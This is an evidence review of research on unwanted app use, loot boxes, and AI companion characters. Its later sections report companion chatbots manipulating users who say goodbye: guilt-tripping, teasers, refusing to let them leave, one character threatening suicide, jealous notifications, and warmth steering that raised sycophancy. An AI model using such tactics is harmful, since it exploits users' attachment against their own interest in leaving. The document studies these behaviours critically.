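No published experiment appears to have varied how predictable an app's rewards are while keeping their size and frequency the same. The popular claim that variable rewards keep people on their phones therefore depends mostly on studies of pigeons and gamblers, and on analogy.

A 2019 trial by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues came fairly close to testing whether the unpredictable timing of notifications matters. It reported that people who got their phone notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than people who got them as usual. Batches at set times are more predictable, but they also interrupt people far less often, which could explain the whole benefit.

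Designers have sometimes considered variable rewards and decided against them. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) describes a health app that gave people a virtual fish for each day they reported on their substance use. The designers chose a nearly fixed schedule, partly because people learn a new behaviour faster when rewards are frequent and regular. They left a gap after every fourth or fifth fish so that users wouldn't tire of the rewards. They had no second group on a variable schedule, so they couldn't tell whether variable rewards would have worked better.

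### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

The best evidence on unwanted use comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and recorded their screen time with an app on their Android phones. Participants used the apps studied, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, for an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

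For three weeks, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their daily use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using an app today therefore seems to increase how much people use it later, which economists call habit formation.

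Separately, a random 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override it immediately. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept those limits until the end of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. People who were already using the apps only as much as they wanted would have little reason to pay for limits.

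### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, nearly twice the effect of the limits. They assume that people feel a temptation at the moment of use that they would disregard if they were deciding in advance.

1. The bonus shows how strongly use responds to money. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so it takes about $2.50/0.93 = $2.68 an hour to cut daily use by one hour.
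2. The limits show how much use comes from temptation. In their first three weeks they cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If they removed all temptation, its strength was 24.3/60 × $2.68, or about $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would bring people down to the level they would choose in advance.
3. The slow fading of the bonus shows how habit adds to temptation. An extra minute a day for three weeks directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those added minutes strengthen the habit too, so a lasting extra minute grows to 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …, which is about 1.96 minutes.

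Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

The experiment measured a fall of 16%, and the rest of the 31% is the model's projection of what would happen once old habits had faded. There is reason to doubt that projection, because if habits weaken as people cut down, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. They also note that their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own stated ideals, and that limits offered without this help would probably have had less effect. However, most of their alternative assumptions give figures above 31%, as does weighting the sample to resemble the American population.

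Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the same experiment, reports that the effect of self-control problems was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were adults, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so today's figure for teenagers could be quite different.

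Unwanted use did only modest measurable harm. The bonus improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The first version of the paper estimates the loss from temptation at about 22 cents per person per day. The loss is small because people would give up the minutes they value least.

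### Trials that change one feature

The limits applied to whole apps, so they can't show whether likes, endless feeds or simply good videos caused the excess use. Researchers have to change one feature at a time to find that out.

Companies constantly test changes to their apps, but they usually measure only how much people use them. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a test on about 2,000 Netflix members in which push notifications had detectably raised viewing by the fourth day. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations raised Netflix viewing by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Neither result shows whether members were glad to have watched more.

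In an independent study of Netflix, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had 76 American users turn off autoplay, and their sessions became shorter. The users could still choose to play the next episode, so some of their earlier viewing had probably continued only because they didn't have to decide to keep watching. But shorter sessions alone don't show that people preferred them.

*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) followed 104 people for a week as they scrolled TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of scrolling, an app on their phones either showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the picture gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The pop-up stopped people soonest. It is easy to dismiss, so those who stopped were probably ready to and needed only a reminder. People who ignored it at first soon came to rate it poorly.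 Every participant was interrupted in one of these ways, so the study can't show how long they would have scrolled otherwise.

Meinhardt and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues turned off several dark patterns, including infinite scrolling, and distraction fell by 21%. Distraction is closer to a measure of unwanted use than screen time is, but because several features were turned off at once, we can't tell which one mattered.

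### When is heavy use an addiction?

Allcott and colleagues call habit formation combined with self-control problems "digital addiction". By this economic definition, someone can be slightly addicted to social media. Psychiatrists use a stricter definition. *Searching for Social Media Addiction* notes that every addictive disorder in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, requires significant distress or impairment. According to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*, neither the manual's latest revision nor the World Health Organization's classification lists social media addiction. People could still have it, since the manual has grouped gambling disorder with the addictions only since 2013.

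Without agreed criteria, researchers use questionnaires, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose. In *Social Networking Addiction Among Hong Kong University Students*, one scale classed 21.5% of students as addicted. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, 5% of the sample scored 19 or more on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has six questions worth one to five points each. Someone who answers "sometimes" to five of them and "often" to the sixth reaches 19. One of the questions is about how much time people spend thinking about social media, so someone happily planning a party in a group chat gains points for it.

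People's own descriptions of their app use are also unreliable. In 2025 Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who had worked on the popcorn experiment, published a survey of 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to it, but only 2% reported enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. In a second study, prompting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. Anderson and Wood argue that most of these people have a strong habit, which they could weaken by changing the cues around them. They think the word "addiction" discourages people from trying.

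There are good reasons not to find this reassuring. Two per cent of Instagram's users is tens of millions of people, and a survey of adults is weak evidence about the children in the lawsuits. Like every other figure here, the 2% also depends on the questionnaire and cut-off used. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke, who argues that social media can be addictive, defines addiction as continued, compulsive use despite harm to oneself or others. Someone who loses two hours' sleep every night to a habit they can't break might meet that definition, even if Anderson and Wood wouldn't call it an addiction.

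In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour as well as self-description. They had 95 young adults choose whether to make a physical effort to earn time on TikTok or Netflix. If TikTok worked like a drug, people should have wanted it more than they liked it. The gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok than for Netflix, but only because participants liked TikTok less, not because they were more willing to work for it.

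A second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who didn't. At times, participants could earn only a grey, silent version of the app. Those who felt addicted were no worse at adjusting to it, and scores on the Bergen scale didn't predict participants' behaviour. Gunschera and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the comparison with drug addiction.

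One of their results fits that conclusion less well. Participants overall liked the grey, silent TikTok far less than the normal version, but they were just as willing to work for it, which was the main measure of wanting. Regular popcorn-eaters behaved similarly with stale popcorn. Either the habit is common even among people who don't feel addicted, or the measure doesn't detect real changes in what people want.

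### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Loot boxes allow a better comparison than likes because many games sell some items directly and others only through a prize draw. Surveys cited in *Heavy spenders in digital games* found that 27% to 40% of adolescents bought loot boxes.

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers. Spending on loot boxes statistically accounted for 5.4% of the variation in how severe people's gambling problems were, compared with 0.4% for spending on other in-game items. This difference suggests that the link doesn't simply reflect a tendency to overspend on games. The gamers knew what the study was about, which might have attracted people with gambling problems. But Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, found almost the same link, 5.1%, among 1,172 gamers who didn't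 know the study's topic.

Loot boxes might lead people into gambling by getting them used to paying for a chance at a prize. People who already gamble might also be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people to both. Early research couldn't distinguish between these possibilities because all the studies covered by the review *Loot box engagement* questioned people only once.

Later studies followed people over time. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, surveyed young adults in British Columbia twice, six months apart. Among people who weren't gambling at the first survey, those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to be gambling by the second, and spent more on it. Spending on items sold directly didn't predict who would take up gambling. An earlier study by the same team and another of Spanish adolescents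 had similar results.

This weakens the idea that gambling always comes first, but doesn't rule it out. Of the 83 non-gamblers at the start, 35 had gambled before, so some were returning to it. Only 54 answered the second survey. The analysis of who took up gambling also drew on the results of the team's earlier study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. And an impulsive 19-year-old might buy loot boxes this year and bet on football next year without one causing the other. Whichever explanation is right, a company that sells loot boxes probably earns an unusually large share of its revenue from people who have trouble with gambling, which supports the charge of exploitation.

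### What the four views can claim

People who take engagement as evidence of value can point out that, even on the 31% estimate, users would have chosen more than two-thirds of their minutes in advance. But the extra minutes gained in an A/B test may be the ones users would cut, so this doesn't justify treating those minutes as equally valuable.

Critics of training AI characters to maximise time spent have the most support, because that target would reward unwanted minutes of use, and Allcott and colleagues have estimated how many there are.

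The evidence is less useful to critics who say that apps manipulate people, because people can overuse an honest product, and a trick can take up only a minute of their time. The charge of exploitation is easier to support when a company makes money from advertising shown during time on the app that its users would pay to avoid.

Safety critics have to show that apps injure people, and overuse alone isn't an injury. Lost sleep is the kind of harm they have in mind, and in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, both the bonus and the limits made people less likely to report losing sleep to their phones. But the changes in overall wellbeing were small, which suggests that a typical adult would have a weak case for having been harmed.

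An experiment could settle much of the dispute over variable rewards by combining a change of feature with self-set limits. A photo app could deliver the same number of likes to everyone, at fixed times for half its users and at unpredictable times for the rest, and offer limits to a random half of each group. Suppose daily use came out like this:

| Likes arrive | Minutes without limits | Minutes with limits |
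|---|---|---|
| At fixed times | 60 | 55 |
| Unpredictably | 75 | 58 |

Unpredictable likes would have added 15 minutes a day. The limits would have removed 17 minutes in the group with unpredictable likes and only 5 in the other group, so about 12 of the 15 extra minutes would be unwanted. If the limits had removed only 5 minutes in both groups, people would have wanted all 15, and defenders of the feature would have a strong case. The trial would have to last for months, so that habits had time to form, and researchers would have to ask about sleep as well as minutes. The trial would also miss people who don't realise that they overuse the app and so never set a limit. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people underestimate their own temptation by about a quarter.

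## Do AI characters keep people from leaving?

Users of AI characters sometimes say that they want to stop, whereas researchers studying feeds usually have to infer this from the time limits people set for themselves. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in about 11% to 23% of real conversations across three apps, more often in the longer ones. Anything a user writes after saying goodbye is use they hadn't planned when they said it.

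### How characters reply to a goodbye

The researchers then said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps, using phrases such as "I think I'll log off now". Each goodbye followed a conversation of only four exchanges, on a new account or in a fresh chat. Two of the researchers sorted the apps' replies by tactic and rarely disagreed.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
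| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the character | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Teaser (fear of missing out) | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back or refuses permission to go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

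The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have combined tactics.

PolyBuzz's characters used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that this was much higher than anyone on the team had expected. The wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative replies.

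The most common tactic is also the mildest. The character says the two were only starting to get to know each other, which is true after four exchanges, and a human host might say the same to a departing guest. Even leaving out these replies, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative.

The 37.4% figure gives every app equal weight, so it isn't the rate a typical user meets. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so those apps' figures depend partly on which characters they chose. De Freitas and colleagues argue that tactics which appear after four exchanges must be part of an app's default behaviour. That is fair for new users, but *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) notes that companion apps often behave differently once an account has a history.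 A character with a year of stored notes might plead more or less than a new one.

### An experiment with six replies

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The app then told participants that their required time was over and had them send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Five came from the audit, and the sixth wished the person a calm and peaceful day. Participants could then keep chatting for up to ten minutes or press a prominent button to end the conversation.

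The table shows average use after the reply. Its last column comes from a separate survey of 1,137 people, who read one of the exchanges and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent | Messages sent | Words written | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 | 46 |
| Teaser | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 | 74 |
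| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The teaser, in which Jessie mentions having one more thing to say, worked best by a wide margin. News reports often quote a fourteenfold increase in engagement, which refers to the messages people sent after a teaser. The multiple is large because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the teaser kept people 82 seconds longer and drew about three and a half more messages, averaging five words each.

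The other tactics gained roughly one message, often a second goodbye. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the teaser with a plain goodbye after conversations of five and 15 minutes. The teaser worked equally well after both, which suggests it doesn't depend on a bond. But both groups had only just met the character, so the result is weak evidence of how a plea would work after six months.

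### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when Jessie replied to their goodbye, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then tested whether each reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer.

Curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people wrote a quick rebuke and left. One person answered the restraint message with "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

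In the second experiment, which gives the clearest evidence on enjoyment, people who got the teaser were 15 to 18 points more curious, on a 100-point scale, than those who got a plain goodbye. But both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing, around 57 points. This counts against the idea that people stayed because the teaser made them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

The study doesn't show that people wasted the extra minute. The researchers asked what people expected when the reply arrived, but not whether Jessie's "one more thing" had been worth hearing. They also didn't assign feelings at random, so someone who had just stayed for two minutes may have concluded afterwards that they must have been curious.

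Of the people who answered a manipulative reply, 43% were polite, rising to 55% when Jessie said they were leaving too soon and 54% when she said she needed them. One person reassured her, "You have been more than enough". The 43% isn't the share of all participants who stayed out of politeness, because it excludes people who closed the chat without answering, and the coders couldn't tell whether politeness was the reason for a reply.

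### Do the extra minutes pay?

In the survey, restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit. They also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. The teaser had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

A company therefore has most to gain from the tactic that its customers resent least. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people aren't very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, and that regulators may need to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. The company msg global, which employs one of his co-authors, instead uses the results in a blog post to advise businesses to favour polite, "curiosity-driven prompts" over guilt, which is close to recommending the teaser.

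Users who see through a teaser may have some protection. De Freitas and colleagues report in an April 2026 abstract that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. The protection is probably only partial, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people recognised a manipulative design and still said it had influenced them.

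Because participants were assigned at random, Jessie's replies almost certainly caused the differences. It is less clear what the differences mean for an app. Participants didn't decide for themselves to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to go on, while others may have wanted to get to their next paid task. They also had a reason to leave promptly, because they didn't know that the researchers would pay for extra minutes. On the other hand, people in a study may feel they ought to answer.

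The plain goodbye also closed the conversation. If Jessie had instead asked people what they were doing that evening, many would probably have told her, and few would call the question manipulative. Without a question like that for comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

The gain in use may also be tiny. Weighting the experiment's results by how often each tactic appeared in the audit gives about 40 extra seconds per manipulative reply. Suppose a fifth of conversations include a goodbye and 37.4% of goodbyes get such a reply. The average gain is then

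0.2 × 0.374 × 40 ≈ 3 seconds per conversation

which is 0.3% of a 15-minute chat. Since expected use is inversely proportional to churn, a rise in daily churn from 5% to 5.02% would cancel it. A company that used the teaser at every goodbye would gain about 16 seconds per conversation, or nearly 2%, and churn would have to rise to about 5.1% before it lost by doing so.

This calculation assumes that a plea affects only the conversation in which it appears. If pleas make a character seem more attached and so bring people back the next day, a company could gain far more. The survey can't show whether pleas raise or lower retention, because people who say they would quit a fictional app after one message might forgive a character they like. A company could find out by removing the pleas for a random half of its users and comparing retention after three months.

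### Leaving after months together

Real users leave characters they have known for far longer than 15 minutes. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) held interviews of about an hour with 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI character between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Six of the relationships had ended.

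One woman wanted to leave a Character.AI boyfriend that had become possessive and told her to change her dress before a party. It begged her to stay and threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't a real person, but it frightened her enough that she is wary of trying another. A second woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the character told her it had missed her. A man who tried to give up Kindroid went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive, although none had pleaded with him to return.

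Much of what kept people talking happened long before they tried to leave. Characters kept asking follow-up questions after the user had reached a natural stopping point. One sent a woman jealous notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend. Another would block its user during arguments, and she used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, so she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning they benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. They recommend characters that accept a breakup gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it.

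Their interviews qualify the finding that guilt doesn't keep people chatting. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to play little part in a single session, because people mostly feel it towards those they are close to. One woman, who had been in a relationship with her character for more than a year, swore to it every morning that she loved it, and it said it didn't believe her. She came to think that it might need company more than she did. An experiment where people have no history with the character would miss this kind of obligation.

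The study can't show how common any of this is, because the participants volunteered, some after posting publicly about their relationships, and chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker also write that the characters "are designed to hold onto their users", but they studied what the characters wrote and how users felt about it, not how companies designed the characters.

A character that resists a breakup may harm the user even if the user eventually leaves. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. It describes grief comparable to human loss among users whose companions ended through an update or a shutdown. A character that talks users out of leaving may therefore deprive them of an easier ending.

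### Do general-purpose assistants behave the same way?

Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. When one man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When he left for school, it told him to enjoy his day and report back that night. General-purpose models can therefore produce clingy messages when they play a partner, but this is little evidence of how they respond to someone asking about tax.

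Tests of assistants give very different impressions, partly because they count different things. According to *AI Watchdog*, DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations with 14 models. But DarkBench also counts favouring the maker's own brand, which has nothing to do with users saying goodbye. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) sorts manipulative replies into five categories. Only one concerns prolonged or repeated use, and it includes excessive flattery. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) is similarly broad, covering emotional manipulation, the extraction of personal data and pressure to spend money.

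*EUDAIMONIA* has a narrower test for "engagement hooks", which covers cliffhangers, unfinished business that gives the user a reason to return, and guilt about the user's absence. It also counts "It's so great to see you!", but treats people who asked for a chatty friend or companion as a special case. So the greeting could fail the test in an assistant but pass in a companion app.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four general-purpose models with 368 prompts about companionship. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests how eight leading models respond when simulated users gradually express more attachment over conversations of up to 12 turns. In this pattern, the user expresses a little attachment, the model accepts it, and the next message goes a little further, until the model is playing a part it would have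 refused at the start. A model that ends up pleading this way has agreed with the user at each step, which is a different fault from pleading with a stranger after four exchanges.

Assistants have used teasers too. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to cut down on endings such as "you'll never believe". The news aggregator Particle.news reports that users had found them annoying and that some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. These forum complaints don't show how many people left, but they suggest that a teaser that does a company no harm when people read it once may drive them away when they read it every day.

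De Freitas and colleagues didn't include a general-purpose assistant in their audit. To compare ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with PolyBuzz or Replika, researchers would have to send the assistants the same goodbyes, with and without a companion persona.

### Where the pleas come from

A company can write a plea itself, on a button or in the model's hidden instructions. The audit contains no evidence that any of the five companies did so. According to msg global, De Freitas thinks firms may not always realise what their chatbots are doing.

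Training characters for engagement might also favour pleas to stay. But Chai, which has published a method for such training, had the lowest rate of the five apps. This is only weak evidence against the training explanation, because the researchers reached Chai's characters through a programming interface instead of the app and may not have tested the same system that its users talk to.

The model may simply be imitating people. Novels and television scripts are full of lovers who beg each other not to go. *Don't Make Your AI Beg*, a Substack post by sphill33, argues that a model told it is about to be shut down writes a deathbed scene because the prompt sets up that genre. "I'm leaving now" could work in the same way, especially if the character's description calls for drama. For *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) spoke to a customised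 version of Claude that described itself as "possessive, protective, devoted". Another user had created the Character.AI boyfriend that threatened suicide, modelling it on a mentally ill character from a book.

Differences between apps fit this explanation fairly well. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that Character.AI's replies to vulnerable users followed no dominant pattern, which it attributes to the mix of user-made characters, while Replika's single persona mostly asked follow-up questions. Engagement could still play a part even if nobody at the company wrote clingy characters or trained a model to cling. If clingy characters get more use and an app puts its most-used characters on the front screen, new users will meet more of them.

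Researchers could test whether engagement training makes characters plead with users to stay by giving one model the same characters and the same goodbyes before and after the training. If pleas became more common, the training would be responsible for the increase. Researchers could then remove words like "possessive" from the character descriptions and see how many pleas remained. A model that imitates fiction should be dramatic in any emotional scene, whereas one that has learned to keep users from leaving should plead mainly when they are about to go. The audit coded only replies to goodbyes, so it can't distinguish the two.

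Outsiders can run the timing test on any app, but they would need the company's help to compare its model before and after training. The company's hidden instructions and A/B test results would also show whether anyone there wrote the pleas, or noticed that they worked and kept them.

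## Are people better or worse off after months with an AI character?

Daily conversation over weeks or months could affect people much more, for better or worse, than a plea at goodbye, which delays most people by a minute or two. The most detailed test comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues signed up 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how warm each person's model was. They also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about their feelings and personal lives, and the other half to talk about British policy.

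### Turning warmth up and down

The simplest way to make a model friendlier is to tell it to be friendly in its hidden instructions, but a user can undo this by asking it to act more like a tool. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They collected about 16,000 examples in which a warm and a cold reply answered the same message. From these they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations and cold ones more likely when subtracted. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer of the model and *v* for the steering vector, the model carries on from

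*h* + λ*v*

where λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and acted to build a bond. At λ = −1 it was formal and impersonal. At 0 it was ordinary Llama 3.1, the model that Meta also started from for its characters. Each participant got one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

The vector that made the models warmer also made them more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, which covered a wider range of λ than the trial, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the warm models' effects may therefore come from flattery.

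### Liking fell while attachment grew

After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold models. A company that compares two versions after one conversation would overestimate how much people will keep enjoying the warmer one. People found the warm and cold models equally helpful throughout.

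Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations had finished. This feeling, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, so it may partly reflect the end of a pleasant, paid routine. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale. People with warm models also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than people with cold ones, after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start. Yet in every group, people felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed.

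At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that they were shutting down the servers and offered them a chance to say goodbye first, for no extra pay. Of those who finished, 44% accepted. In a parallel study of people who had talked to the model only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, below the level of the warmest model, which put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, already closer to the peak than to zero.

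None of this measurably changed people's health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing), with a margin of error of 0.05, and by 0.04 in social health (loneliness and contact with others), with a margin of 0.06. These margins are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect of a month's extra warmth. But everyone in the trial talked to a model, so the comparison can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

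The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the warmth. After a month, the emotional health of people who talked about their feelings was only 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who talked about policy. The group that discussed feelings did about as well as people in the single-conversation study, while the policy group did better. Talking about feelings may therefore have done no harm, but taken time away from conversations that would have helped more.

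### What the "number needed to harm" counts

An average can hide a minority who become dependent. To look for such a minority, Kirk and colleagues fitted two straight lines for each participant, one for liking the model and one for separation distress. They then sorted participants by whether each line went up or down.

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
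| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less, because addiction also increases wanting without increasing liking.

That label is stronger than the lines can support. Someone whose liking fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone who dreads every weekend. Liking fell for 41% of participants and distress rose for 68%. If the two had been unrelated, about 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would have been in the dependency group, which is more than actually were. For most people, wanting and liking moved together.

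The comparison between the random groups is more informative. Doctors use the number needed to harm to describe how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that roughly 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. The difference was larger, at one more person in every 11, when people who had a warm model and emotional topics were compared with people who had a cold model and policy topics.

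In this trial, a person counts as harmed if they fall into one cell of the table, which may mean nothing worse than being a little sad to stop. The trial gives fair evidence that warmth leads some people to want more of something they enjoy less, but no basis for saying that 23% of users are dependent.

### Relief that may not last

Other experiments have found that AI companions do reduce loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes work by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. They also found relief in a week-long study, and attribute it mainly to people feeling heard.

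A longer trial, Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, had a different result. It assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student picked at random, chatting with a supportive AI friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The team had expected the chatbot to help as much as the stranger.

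Both results can be right. Suppose a man chats with an AI character every evening for a fortnight. His loneliness is 60 on a 100-point scale before each chat, drops to 50 afterwards, and is back at 60 the next day. Researchers who question him before and after each chat will find a 10-point benefit every time, but if they question him only at the start and end of the fortnight, they will find none. Kirk and colleagues saw something like this with mood. Warm models lifted it slightly more than cold ones after each conversation, but the difference shrank over the month. Relief that lasts an evening can still be worth having, though it is a smaller benefit than a lasting reduction in loneliness.

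A fellow student also offers things a chatbot can't, such as company in lectures. The pairs in Li's trial had met briefly in person beforehand, and it isn't clear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The result may have as much to do with meeting someone at the start of university as with the limits of AI.

The design of the product probably matters too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also mentions a six-week study in which college students who got a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't get the app. That app was built to improve wellbeing, so the result can't be used to defend apps built to keep people talking.

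### Taking the AI away

The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people are better off with AI than without it. It randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported that voice initially seemed to ease loneliness. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With about 330 people in each voice or text group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of a standard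 deviation or more, so the trial could easily have missed smaller ones.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to let a browser extension block AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile, and the difference remained two weeks after the break ended. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but their emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't change.

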